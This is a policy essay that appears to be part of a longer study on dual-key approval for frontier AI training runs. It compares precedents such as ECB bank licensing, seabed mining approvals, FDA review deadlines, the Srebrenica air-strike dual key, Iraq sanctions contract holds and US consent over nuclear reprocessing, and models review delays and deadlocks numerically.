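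The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would apply something similar to AI. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), government-licensed private auditors would have 72 hours to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to judge whether to block a model before its release. A company also wouldn't need the Secretary's permission to begin a training run.

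### A bank licence from two authorities

Under Article 14 of Regulation 1024/2013, a company that wants to open a bank in the euro area has to satisfy both its national authority and the ECB. The company applies to the national authority, which checks the application against national law. If the application fails, the authority rejects it without involving the ECB. If it passes, the authority sends the ECB a draft decision to grant the licence. The draft takes effect unless the ECB objects within ten working days, a period it can extend once by another ten if it has good reason.

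Either authority can therefore refuse a licence, but only the national one has to approve it explicitly. The ECB may object only if the applicant fails to meet the conditions in EU law. It must let the applicant comment on its objections before it decides, and it must give its reasons in writing. After the decision, the applicant can take the case to a review board of five outside experts, which has two months to give an opinion.

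Related rules stop the national authority from using up the ECB's review time. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) gives a national authority six months to notify an applicant of a refusal, with a different starting date if the application was incomplete. If the authority wants to grant the licence, it must send its draft to the ECB at least 20 working days before its own time limit ends, according to the text published by Better Regulation, a legal database. Those 20 days cover the ECB's ten days plus its ten-day extension. Britain's AI Security Institute had no such protection when the White House wanted the American review to go first.

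The ECB must still support the draft or object to it within the ten days, according to Better Regulation's *Article 78 ECB decisions on applications* (2014), although the law also provides for its failure to do either. Within the ECB, however, approval by silence is routine. Under what it calls the non-objection procedure, a supervisory board drafts the bank's decisions, and they stand unless the Governing Council, its highest body, objects in time. The procedure can confirm a refusal as easily as a licence, so it favours whoever wrote the draft.

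Deemed approval is fairly safe here because another authority has already examined and approved the application. The ECB can also withdraw a licence later, after consulting the national authority, so there is usually time to correct a mistaken approval.

A similar rule for the example run would be much riskier. Only A's regulator would have said yes, and the agency exists because that regulator may favour A's company. Withdrawing consent would stop further training, but it would not recover a stolen checkpoint. The agency would also have little time, since ten working days normally span two weeks and a full set of tests in the earlier example takes ten of those fourteen days. And if the agency did no review at all, no agency official would have to sign anything.

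### How the seabed Council approves a mining plan

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A company needs a state to sponsor it and then the Authority to approve its plan of work. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* sets the voting rules. It followed four years of talks to address industrialised countries' objections to the original treaty, but the United States never joined and issues its own licences.

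The Legal and Technical Commission examines the plan and decides by majority whether to recommend it to the Authority's Council, which has 36 member states. The Council must approve a recommended plan unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of its four chambers. If the Council makes no decision within 60 days, or a longer period it chooses, the plan is approved. The agreement doesn't limit how long that period can be.

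Silence has no such effect if the Commission recommends rejection or makes no recommendation. The Council may still approve the plan, but if it cannot reach consensus, it needs a two-thirds majority in favour, and no chamber may have a majority voting against it.

Three of the chambers have four members each. One represents large consumers or importers of the minerals, another represents the biggest investors in seabed mining, and the third represents major exporters of the same minerals mined on land. The fourth chamber consists of the developing countries elected to the remaining seats.

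These chambers make a recommended plan very hard to reject. If all 36 members vote, rejection takes at least 24 votes, including at least three in each four-member chamber. Two investor states could save a plan that the other 34 members wanted to reject, because a 2–2 split is not a majority of the investors' chamber. Without a recommendation, 13 votes against would stop the same plan, as would three in any four-member chamber. Most of the power over an ordinary application therefore lies with the Commission.

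Some early applicants faced an even lighter check. If a company had done substantial work before the treaty came into force, and its sponsoring state certified that it had spent at least $30 million on research and exploration, the Authority had to accept that it was financially and technically qualified. Registered "pioneer investors" could have their exploration plans treated as approved once they supplied the required documents and a certificate that they had met their earlier obligations.

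An AI agency could borrow the division between experts and politicians without copying the numbers. Its technical staff would have to approve the example run, and its board could then reject the run only by voting to do so within a fixed period. B could neither block the run by failing to vote nor reject it alone, which is a considerable advantage over requiring every board member to approve.

The seabed rule would protect A too well, though. A chamber for the four biggest investors in AI would almost certainly include A, which could then block the rejection of its own company's run with one ally's help. A better rule would let a simple majority of the board reject a run and would exclude the applicant's home state from the vote. The agency would also have to choose its technical staff carefully, since a bad recommendation would be hard to reverse.

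### Fifteen members who must all agree

Suppose instead that the agency's board has 15 members, that all of them must consent, and that each refuses 5% of applications. If they decide independently, the chance that an application passes is:

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46, or 46%

More than half of all applications would fail, even though each member approved 19 out of 20. If each member also missed the deadline for 5% of applications, only 0.90¹⁵, or about 21%, would pass under affirmative approval. If silence counted as consent, about 46% would still pass.

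Requiring more than one objection to block a run makes a large difference.

| Objections needed to block a run | Share of applications that pass |
|---|---|
| One | 46% |
| Two | 83% |
| Three | 96% |

These percentages are unreliable as forecasts because members of an international board do not decide independently. They see the same evidence, so an alarming test result is likely to produce several refusals at once. Allies also tend to vote together. If the 15 members formed three blocs of five and each bloc always acted as one, 86% of applications would pass (0.95³), and if all 15 always agreed, 95% would pass.

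A rival on the board has the opposite effect. If B refused half of A's applications and the other 14 members each refused 5%, only about 24% would pass. B might also withhold consent to a run it has no objection to, in order to win a concession on something else. The UN committee that vetted exports to Iraq under sanctions also had 15 members, any of which could hold up a contract indefinitely.

Counting silence as consent helps when members are slow, absent or unwilling to approve openly. It doesn't stop a member from objecting, which B could do just by sending a letter.

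### What deadlines did to drug reviews

A deadline can also change the decisions that reviewers do make. The best evidence comes from American drug regulation. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency agreed to meet review deadlines for 90% of applications. The deadlines were six months for a priority drug and 12 months, later reduced to ten, for a standard one.

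The FDA's average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But a drug was not automatically approved when the agency missed a deadline. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* quotes the FDA's Janet Woodcock saying that the agency would not approve a drug if it was not ready. The pressure to meet deadlines came from the fees, because the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars for its staff if it was late too often.

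Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box", the FDA's strongest label warning, compared with 3% of the others.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For the near-deadline drugs, the odds of a safety problem were 0.14 / 0.86, or about 0.16. For the others, they were 0.03 / 0.97, or about 0.03. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5.3.

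The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, approval near a deadline would be normal, and therefore a poor sign of haste.

In July 2008 Carpenter published corrected figures. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA's records were also missing many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected figures, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The odds ratio falls to about 3.4. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings could change the result a lot.

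In a larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen about twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, a peak appeared at the original 12-month deadline. When Congress moved that deadline to ten months, approvals in the tenth month rose sharply, which is good evidence that the deadline caused the rush.

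The researchers then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease each one treated, its novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the larger number probably depends on few cases. Dosage forms of these drugs also left the market more often (odds ratio 1.54), but that difference was not statistically significant.

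Carpenter and colleagues found evidence in data on the FDA's advisory committees that the damage occurs late in the review. Officials short of time may cut their final discussions, or spend less effort on the label and on warning doctors about the drug's risks.

FDA economists continued to dispute the link with safety. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argued that the 2012 paper contained errors and omitted other obvious explanations. It found no robust or statistically significant relationship with cleaned data and further controls. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law.

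That second finding is compatible with Carpenter's. The law gave the FDA more staff as well as deadlines, and the extra staff could have improved most reviews while the deadlines made a few worse. Comparing drugs from before and after 1992 measures the two effects together. Still, the evidence that deadlines made drugs less safe is much weaker than the evidence that they changed the timing of approvals.

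The 2008 researchers, quoted in Psychiatric Times, concluded that relying "more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews efficient with less risk. This conclusion does not depend much on the exact odds ratio. For an AI agency, it would mean paying for enough reviewers before promising a decision in 60 days.

### If the AI evaluator runs out of time

OpenAI proposed a stronger kind of deadline in its blueprint for American AI law, published on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) reproduces the text with comments in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The most capable models would need an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small testing centre in the Commerce Department, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or anything else, developers could deploy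 the model "without penalty".

OpenAI would introduce the requirement only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. The company also wanted to keep one government office from becoming the sole gatekeeper for new models, and Khan accepts that this concern is legitimate. But she objects that the rule would bind companies least when the evaluator was busiest. The American AI Security Act has the same default.

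CAISI could easily run out of time. In August Sexton put its budget at $15 million, more than the Associated Press's later figure, and judged this too little for systematic reviews. Khan notes that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year. She expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts, since the companies can pay them more.

Suppose that the evaluator finishes 60% of its reviews on time, and that a finished review catches 90% of hazards. An unfinished one catches none. The share of hazards caught is then:

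0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, or 54%

An evaluator that rushed to finish every review would do better, even if it caught only 70% of hazards. An evaluator that took more time to complete the unfinished 40% of reviews would also do better, since it would catch 90% of hazards overall.

The 54% estimate is probably too high for a real deadline. It holds only if dangerous models are as likely as safe ones to receive a complete review, and dangerous models may well take longer because reviewers have to investigate anything worrying they find. If the evaluator finished only 40% of its reviews of dangerous models, it would catch 36% of hazards. Companies could reduce that share further by submitting several applications at once or answering questions slowly.

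The same rule would weaken the second key. In the earlier example, A's regulator misses 10% of hazards. Adding an independent agency that also misses 10% reduces the share that gets past both to 1%. If silence counts as approval and the agency finishes only 60% of its reviews, the share is 4.6%. If the two authorities' misses are correlated at *ρ* = 0.5, those unfinished reviews raise the share from 5.5% to 7.3%, not much better than the 10% that A's regulator misses alone.

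These calculations count a hazard as caught when a reviewer finds it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company could learn of a hazard from CAISI and still release the model if it published the findings and its response. A dual-key rule would let the agency refuse approval if it found the hazard in time.

### Other answers to a slow reviewer

Khan suggests giving a late evaluator a time-limited extension instead of granting the company automatic permission. This keeps some pressure on the evaluator and protects the company from an open-ended wait. But the law still needs a rule for what happens if the extension expires without a decision.

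The treaty could handle delays that the company causes by stopping the clock, as the World Health Organization's procedure for medicines does. For the example run, the agency could stop the clock when it asked for a missing test result and restart it when the result arrived. A hostile reviewer could keep the clock stopped by asking more questions, so the treaty might allow only two pauses of up to 15 days each. If the company had still not answered when the pauses ran out, the agency could refuse the application for lack of evidence.

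The agency first checks whether the file contains every required part. The review period starts only when the file is complete, so companies have no reason to send in an empty one to secure an early deadline. The agency should have to list all the gaps at once, perhaps within ten working days, because otherwise it could delay the review by finding a new one each fortnight. If it misses that deadline, the file counts as complete. Silence can safely count as a yes at this stage because it only starts the review.

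Under deemed refusal, silence at the end of the review period counts as a refusal. This protects the public when an agency is overloaded, but it lets a hostile board block a run without giving a reason. It is still better for the company than affirmative approval with no deadline, because the company can appeal the refusal. The appeal body could order the agency to finish its work by a certain date, and should be able to do so without judging the safety of the run.

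American law has ways to hurry an agency without treating its silence as approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, which covers rulemaking, lists target dates, binding deadlines and penalties for late agencies. People harmed by a delay can also sue to compel an action that the law requires. An international agency would need an equivalent of the courts that hear these suits. One model is the seabed agreement, which lets a company's sponsor challenge the rejection of a plan through the treaty's dispute procedures.

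Review periods could also grow with the size of the run. The agency might have 60 days for a run of 10²⁷ operations and another 30 for every tenfold increase. A larger run is more likely to produce abilities that nobody has tested before, and the company will usually have planned it further ahead. But a modest run that uses a new training method may need more attention than a bigger version of a familiar one, so the agency should also be able to claim a longer period for new methods.

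A two-week completeness check, a 60-day review and two 15-day pauses add up to 104 days, which is longer than the example run. The company could avoid most of the wait by applying while it was still building its data centre, but some of its evidence about earlier models would be out of date when training began.

The rules could instead let silence authorise only part of a run. If the agency was late, the company could perform the first 10²⁶ operations, which would take about nine days, but would then have to stop until it had an answer. Sexton argues that decisions to release or block a model should be temporary and reversible where possible, and a short provisional start comes closer to that than permission for the full 90 days. The partial run would still produce a model that somebody could steal, and a company with a half-used data centre would put more pressure on the agency to approve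 the rest.

The most promising combination for a dual-key rule uses different defaults for the agency's staff and its board. The staff would have to approve the run in writing, and if they missed their deadline, the law would treat the run as refused, with a right of appeal. After the staff approved it, the board's silence for 30 days would confirm their decision. Members such as B could still vote against the run, but they could not stop it by staying away. If the chips required the agency's signature, its staff would need the authority to sign when the 30 days ended. Otherwise, the board could block the run by never releasing the key.

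## Delay and deadlock

A developer waiting for an answer may face a delay, in which both authorities eventually decide, or a deadlock, in which one authority withholds approval however long the developer waits. More staff can shorten a delay but will rarely end a deadlock. The United Nations and NATO, which both had to approve air strikes in Bosnia, experienced a delay and a deadlock in the same week.

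### Two keys for NATO's aircraft

During the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995, the UN had lightly armed peacekeepers on the ground and NATO had aircraft overhead. *The fall of Srebrenica* (United Nations, 1999), the UN Secretary-General's report on the worst massacre of the war, describes how the two organisations shared control of the bombing.

NATO's council approved the dual-key procedure for air strikes in Bosnia on 9 August 1993. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, had to authorise the first use of air power. Each strike then needed the agreement of both the UN force commander and the head of NATO's southern command, and each man needed authority from his own organisation. In NATO, ambassadors from 16 countries had to decide unanimously. The Independent's *Bosnia* said this requirement had raised fresh doubts about whether the alliance would ever act.

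The UN distinguished close air support, which protected peacekeepers under attack, from air strikes, which could hit distant targets for a wider military or political purpose. Boutros-Ghali kept the key for air strikes. In 1994 he gave the key for close air support to his special representative, Yasushi Akashi, who vetoed several requests, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

NATO hoped that the threat of bombing would lift the siege of Sarajevo, while UN officials feared that Bosnian Serb forces would retaliate against peacekeepers.

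The arrangement could still work when the UN and NATO agreed. In February 1994, after a mortar round killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market, NATO gave the warring parties ten days to move their heavy weapons 20 km from the city centre or put them under UN control. They mostly complied, and the shooting fell substantially.

### The requests of July 1995

Srebrenica was a besieged, mainly Muslim town that the Security Council had declared a "safe area". About 150 Dutch fighting troops faced some 2,000 Bosnian Serb soldiers with tanks and artillery. A Dutch request for air support had to pass through UN headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb.

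| Date | What happened to the request for close air support |
|---|---|
| 6 July | Tuzla approved it. The chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged it, because he thought air power was only for a last resort |
| 8 July | Sarajevo discouraged it again and preferred to withdraw the soldiers under fire |
| 10 July, evening | Tuzla and Sarajevo approved it. The force commander in Zagreb put it off until morning, partly because it was dark |
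| 11 July | The Dutch asked at about 07:45. Zagreb received the request at about 11:00, and Akashi approved it at 12:17 |

On 9 July an aide told Akashi that the UN headquarters in Zagreb had received no requests for air support, which was true because the UN command in Sarajevo had stopped them. That evening the UN warned the Serbs that it would call in NATO aircraft if they attacked a new Dutch blocking position.

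By the morning of 11 July, the Dutch were sheltering in their bunkers, believing that air strikes would begin automatically, but their superiors were waiting to hear that the Serbs had resumed their attack. NATO aircraft had been in the air since 06:00 and had to return to Italy to refuel. One request may have lost half an hour because it was incomplete or on the wrong form, or because the fax line was down.

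A Serb flag was flying in the town by 14:07. At about 14:40, nearly seven hours after the first request that morning, two aircraft dropped two bombs. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch captives and shell the refugees, and the Dutch defence minister asked Akashi to stop the attack, which he did. Serb forces then murdered more than 7,000 men and boys.

The UN command in Sarajevo in effect refused air support on 6 and 8 July, although nobody formally decided to. On the morning of 11 July, the main problem was delay. The need for NATO's approval contributed little to the refusals or the delay, since NATO had aircraft ready and was waiting for the UN. The lost days matter because Serb documents and officials suggest that the attack began with limited aims and expanded when it met so little resistance.

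An international AI agency could fail in the same way if several of its offices could stop an application before it reached the official who held the key. The company should therefore file directly with that official, who would have to record the date and reason for each decision.

### Whether the dual key was the cause

According to the United Nations report, senior UN officials were reluctant to bomb because they thought it would make the UN a party to the war and disrupt aid. They also feared losing control once they had turned the key, and they feared reprisals against peacekeepers. Serb forces had taken UN personnel hostage weeks earlier. The same reluctance would have applied if the UN had held the only key, but it might have been bypassed if NATO had.

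Twenty years later, diplomats, officers and officials from the period met in The Hague. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015) records that they agreed the dual key had hampered an effective response. But they also blamed an unclear mandate, poor intelligence and the lack of any agreed strategy for ending the war.

General Rupert Smith, who commanded the UN troops in Bosnia in 1995, traced the trouble to governments' earlier decision to put two forces under different political control in the same space. Governments then used the dual key to link the two forces, he said in the conference transcript *International Decision Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015). He added that any military staff college would have thrown out an officer who proposed this arrangement.

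A Dutch television documentary offered a different explanation, according to The Irish Times' *Dutch TV says Ratko Mladic's Serb forces were safe from Nato strikes* (2015). It alleged that Washington, after consulting Paris and London, had decided on 28 May 1995 to suspend air strikes because the Serbs held some 450 peacekeepers. If so, NATO's leading members were hesitating too, and the town might have fallen even if NATO could have approved strikes alone.

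In *De val van Srebrenica* (2016), the Dutch war-studies institute NIOD examined the newer evidence and concluded that the three countries had not secretly agreed to withhold air support systematically from the Dutch. The peace organisation PAX accepted that conclusion but pointed out that the countries had not released all their files. A temporary pause in air strikes would be compatible with NIOD's finding, because it would not amount to a promise to refuse every request.

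The UN was reluctant for other reasons, and the dual key let it hold up NATO action. Removing the UN's key would have helped only if NATO's governments had been willing to act alone.

### The same two keys in August

NATO and the UN did bomb heavily seven weeks later, still using two keys. On 25 July NATO's council authorised air strikes to defend another safe area, Goražde, whenever the UN and NATO commanders both judged them necessary. It extended the authorisation to three more areas on 1 August. Akashi worried that strikes would become almost automatic, but Boutros-Ghali backed the plan and delegated the UN key to the force commander in Zagreb. The Los Angeles Times reported an American proposal to bypass the force commander too and give the key to Smith.

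On 28 August another mortar attack killed 37 people in and around the same Sarajevo market. Smith held the key by chance, because the force commander was away on personal business and his authority had passed to Smith. After waiting for a group of peacekeepers to leave Serb-held territory, Smith turned the key at about 20:00 without consulting his superiors. Officials in New York found out six hours later. NATO's commander agreed, and the bombing began at 03:00 on 30 August.

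The commanders also reversed the rule for stopping the strikes. According to the United Nations report, the strikes would continue until both commanders judged that the threat to Sarajevo had ended, so neither could stop them alone.

Delegation worked in August because governments had already agreed on a purpose, and because the UN had moved many of its troops out of the Serbs' reach. If political leaders had still disagreed, they would have had good reason not to delegate.

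### Contracts on hold for Iraq

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council imposed sanctions. It later let Iraq sell oil to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods. A committee of the Council's members reviewed the contracts, and any member could delay one indefinitely, as MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* (2002) explains.

UN News' *Iraq* reports that in one week of May, before the rules changed, the committee released 24 contracts worth $42 million and put another 24 on hold, worth $238.4 million. This brought the total on hold to about $3.7 billion. One electricity contract accounted for $147 million of that week's increase.

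Members often placed holds because the contract lacked technical specifications or because Iraq might use the goods for military as well as civilian purposes. A supplier can resolve the first problem by sending the specifications. The second can last indefinitely, since a diesel locomotive, for example, can always be used to transport soldiers.

The committee sometimes got around the second problem by attaching conditions to its approvals. It approved $10.48 million worth of vaccines, and separately some steel, generators and pesticides, provided that UN observers in Iraq monitored their use. According to UN News, the UN's Iraq office attributed these approvals to the committee's growing confidence in the observers. The committee had also drawn up lists of basic goods, such as food and medical supplies, that could skip its review.

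In May 2002 the Council stopped listing safe goods and instead adopted a Goods Review List of items that might have military uses. It let other civilian goods through without the committee's review. The Congressional Research Service (2003) traces the change to an American plan to ease civilian exports in return for more help keeping weapons technology out of Iraq.

Under the new procedure, exporters had to supply complete technical specifications, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme. UN staff had ten days for a technical evaluation. Experts from the UN's weapons inspectorate and the IAEA then checked the contract against the list.

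The UN did not clear the old backlog at once. UN News' *Over $7 million in humanitarian contracts for Iraq approved under new UN procedures* (2002) reported that the first batch of held contracts approved after reassessment contained 14, worth $7.62 million. That was about 0.2% of the $3.7 billion. The Security Council also had to keep the list up to date, and in December 2002 it adopted changes and ordered regular reviews in *Resolution 1454* (2002).

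An AI agency could use a similar list. Its staff would decide on training runs that closely resembled earlier approved ones, and its board would see only those with a listed feature, such as a new training method or an unusually large increase in compute. Board members would then have fewer chances to block a run. But they would have to agree on the list, and the Iraq list was adopted more than five months after the UN Security Council (2001) noted the proposal for it.

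### How long two reviews take

Suppose A's regulator and the agency each take 30 days on average to review the example run, and review times follow an exponential distribution, in which many reviews finish quickly and a few take much longer. Under this distribution, an unfinished review will take another 30 days on average, however long it has already lasted.

If the agency starts only when A's regulator has finished, the average wait is 30 + 30 = 60 days. If both start together, the earlier review finishes after 15 days on average, because two are under way. The other then takes another 30 days on average, so the average wait is 45 days.

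| Arrangement | Average wait | Chance of waiting more than 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 30 days | 5% |
| Two reviews at the same time | 45 days | 10% |
| Two reviews in sequence | 60 days | 20% |
| Fifteen board members, each reviewing separately at the same time | 100 days | 54% |

Parallel review could be faster than this, because a difficult application would probably slow both authorities. If they always took the same time, the average wait would fall to 30 days, while sequential review would still take 60. The drawback of parallel review is that the agency sometimes reviews a run that A then refuses.

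Applying early would avoid much of this wait. With parallel reviews, applying 45 days before the data centre is ready cuts the average time lost from 45 days to about 13, and applying 90 days before cuts it to three.

Suppose that one application in 20 is deadlocked, meaning that the agency never answers it, and that the others take 30 days on average. The chance that an unanswered application is deadlocked is then about 13% after 30 days, 28% after 60 days and 51% after 90 days. A treaty that sent every unanswered application to ministers after 30 days would therefore mostly send them ordinary delays.

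### What a lost month costs

If each of the 320,000 chips costs $2 an hour to rent, leaving them idle for 45 days costs about $690 million. The company could probably reduce the loss by using some of them for other work, but it may worry more about its competitors' progress.

A 45-day delay uses up half of a three-month lead, a quarter of a six-month lead or an eighth of a one-year lead. If B's companies face no similar review, A's company could lose a six-month lead after four successive runs, each 45 days late. Early applications would make this less likely. The size of a lead is also hard to know, because a competitor can be close behind in programming and much further behind in another skill.

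Some delay is useful. The company can use the time to fix weaknesses in its security, and researchers can learn more about existing models before a stronger one arrives. On this view, a faster review would waste that opportunity, and A's lead makes a pause possible.

How much extra time a delay in country A gives the world as a whole depends on what country B does. Suppose that A's company is ready to start on 1 January and B's on 1 March, 59 days later. Delaying A's company by 45 days postpones the first run of this size by 45 days, but delaying it by 90 days postpones the first run by only 59, because B's company then goes first. If B also waits, all 90 days are available for safety work.

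Despite that reply, waiting is sometimes justified. If the company spends 90 days fixing a serious flaw in its plans, its model will be safer whether or not B has overtaken it. But leaving an application unread in a queue doesn't improve the company's plans. The authorities should ask for extra time only when they can say what they or the company will do with it, and the same rules should apply to B's runs.

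Waiting is also riskier when someone else can take advantage of it. Serb forces advanced on Srebrenica while UN officials considered whether to act. Delaying the example run would carry a similar risk if A's company wanted to use it to build defences against cyber attacks that B could already launch.

### Ways out of a deadlock

Delegating the decision to technical staff removes several layers of review and keeps most applications away from the politicians. It works best when governments have agreed on the criteria beforehand, as they had by August 1995. According to the United Nations report, however, the UN force commander thought in 1993 that publishing thresholds for the use of air power could encourage attacks just below them. A company could likewise plan a run to fall just short of the board's published review list, so the staff should be able to refer an unlisted run to the board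 if they explain why.

If the staff cannot agree, ministers can sometimes make a bargain that officials have no power to make, such as inspections at B's data centres in return for consent to A's run. The prospect of such a bargain also gives B a reason to object in the hope of winning a concession. Ministers may also know less about the problem than their staff. On 8 July 1995, Boutros-Ghali met his senior commanders in Geneva while Serb forces were advancing on Srebrenica, and nobody mentioned the attack. A referral should come with a short joint statement of what the two authorities disagree about and a date for an answer.

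A separate panel could settle disagreements instead. In the earlier example, each authority misses 10% of dangerous runs and wrongly refuses 5% of safe ones. If a panel with the same error rates decides whenever the two disagree, and all three err independently, the share of dangerous runs that go ahead rises from 1% to 2.8%, because the panel will sometimes overrule a correct refusal. The share of safe runs blocked falls from 9.75% to about 0.7%.

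With 20 dangerous and 180 safe applications, the panel would allow about 16 more safe runs and 0.36 more dangerous ones to start. On those figures, it would do more harm than good if allowing a dangerous run is more than about 45 times as harmful as blocking a safe one. It would also end each regulator's veto, as a two-of-three signing rule would.

A panel with a narrower task would preserve more of each authority's power to block a run. It could rule on a disputed fact, such as whether an earlier model had passed a particular test, and leave the decision on the run to the two authorities. The treaty would have to provide for choosing the panel before any dispute arose, perhaps by drawing lots from an agreed list, because the authorities could otherwise deadlock over its members.

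A smaller provisional run can help if the authorities disagree about a forecast. A run of 10²⁶ operations would show whether the company's predictions were accurate up to that size. Approval could depend on observers at the site, as with the vaccines for Iraq. The company would have to stop at the limit and let both authorities test the result.

Both authorities would consent to this partial run, unlike one allowed merely because a reviewer is late. However, success at 10²⁶ would not prove that the run was safe at 10²⁷. Before the small run begins, the objecting authority should write down which results would change its mind. If it cannot name any, more evidence is unlikely to end the deadlock, and the dispute should go to ministers.

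## American consent rights over spent nuclear fuel

Some countries need permission from the US government to reprocess spent nuclear fuel in their own plants, even after their own regulators have licensed the work. This is a form of dual-key approval. Japan, India and South Korea have each tried to relax the US requirement, with different results.

Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from spent fuel, the waste left after a reactor has used enriched uranium to produce power. Some reactors can use the plutonium as fuel, but it is also suitable for bombs, unlike the low-enriched uranium in most reactors. A country that reprocesses spent fuel only to generate electricity therefore also obtains material it could use in weapons.

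When the United States exports nuclear fuel, the buyer's government promises not to reprocess it without US approval. The promise also covers plutonium that forms in the fuel and any fuel used in a US-supplied reactor. A country could avoid the restriction only by getting both its fuel and its reactors elsewhere.

### What American law requires

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a framework agreement with another country before any significant nuclear trade. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists nine conditions for such an agreement, including the consent right over reprocessing. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review the agreement. An agreement that meets all nine conditions can then take effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. The president can exempt an agreement from any of the conditions, but it then takes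 effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it.

Section 131 covers specific decisions under the agreement, called "subsequent arrangements". According to the U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements*, the Secretary of Energy needs the Secretary of State's approval and must consult the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Energy Secretary then publishes a notice, with a finding that the arrangement will not harm American security, and waits at least 15 days. For reprocessing, the Energy Secretary must also send two congressional committees a report explaining the reasons and wait 15 days of congressional session.

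If any of these officials or the Commission thinks the arrangement might significantly help the spread of nuclear weapons, the State Department has 60 days to write an assessment before the notice appears. A difficult request can therefore take 75 days even if everyone meets their deadlines, in addition to any time spent on negotiations.

The strictest test applies to plants that had not reprocessed spent fuel before the law took effect in March 1978. Both secretaries must judge that reprocessing there would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give most weight to timely warning, meaning that the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. Suppose inspectors would notice missing plutonium after 30 days. If the country could make a bomb in 20 days, the warning would come too late, but if it needed a year,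 other governments would have 11 months to respond. For plants that had reprocessed spent fuel before the law took effect, the Energy Secretary only has to try to secure comparable conditions.

A finished AI model would probably fail any similar test, because a thief could start using a copy almost at once.

Section 131 also provides some protection against slow reviews. It requires deadlines for each agency that the Energy Department consults, and provides that applicants should learn at the start what information all the agencies will need. It also states that it is not meant to ban reprocessing permanently.

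### Japan's finished plant

The dispute over Japan's Tokai plant came a year before that law. By February 1977 Japan had built a pilot reprocessing plant and expected to begin trials that year, but it relied on the United States to enrich uranium for its power reactors, according to *Japanese may ask U.S. for stable uranium flow*. Jimmy Carter, who took office as president that January, wanted to keep the plant from operating.

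Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda told a parliamentary committee that nobody had reason to fear a Japanese bomb. The 1973 Arab oil embargo had shown how much Japan depended on imported energy, and Costello reports that Fukuda called the plant a "life or death" issue.

In June, American negotiators explored a modified process that would not produce pure plutonium, and experts from both countries met in Japan to study it. They found no technical solution that satisfied both sides. Mike Mansfield, the new American ambassador, told Carter that stopping the plant would damage relations with Japan and urged a prompt compromise, according to The Japan Times (2003).

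Carter's instructions that August, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Vance*, let the plant start in its planned form with a limited amount of fuel. In return, Japan was to say publicly that it was too early to recycle plutonium in ordinary reactors. It was also to separate only as much plutonium as its research on advanced reactors needed, postpone any major move towards a much larger plant, and let the IAEA inspect continuously. Carter's negotiator could ask for a product that blended the plutonium with other material, but did not have to insist.

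The two governments settled in September. According to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel, but would store the plutonium for an initial two years instead of turning it into reactor fuel. The State Department's *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility* says the talks had significantly strained relations. The governments later extended the settlement to April 1981.

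Japan was allowed to use its plant, and the United States got a limit on the plutonium and more time to argue against using plutonium commercially. Washington might have got more if it had objected before Japan built the plant. Similarly, the agency would find it harder to refuse the example run once the company had installed 320,000 chips.

### From single requests to a 30-year consent

In August 1978 Japan made the first request under section 131, asking permission to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. The United States approved it and handled Japan's requests one at a time for the next decade.

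In the mid-1980s, the United States began giving some countries programmatic consent, meaning advance consent to a whole class of activities. GAO's *B-230201* (1988), a legal opinion from Congress's audit office, describes agreements that let Sweden, Norway and Finland send spent fuel to named plants in Britain and France for 30 years. Britain and France already had nuclear weapons, and returning any plutonium to the Nordic countries still required separate American approval. Two congressmen, a senator and six public interest groups sued over these advance approvals, but a court dismissed the case as unsuitable for judges to decide.

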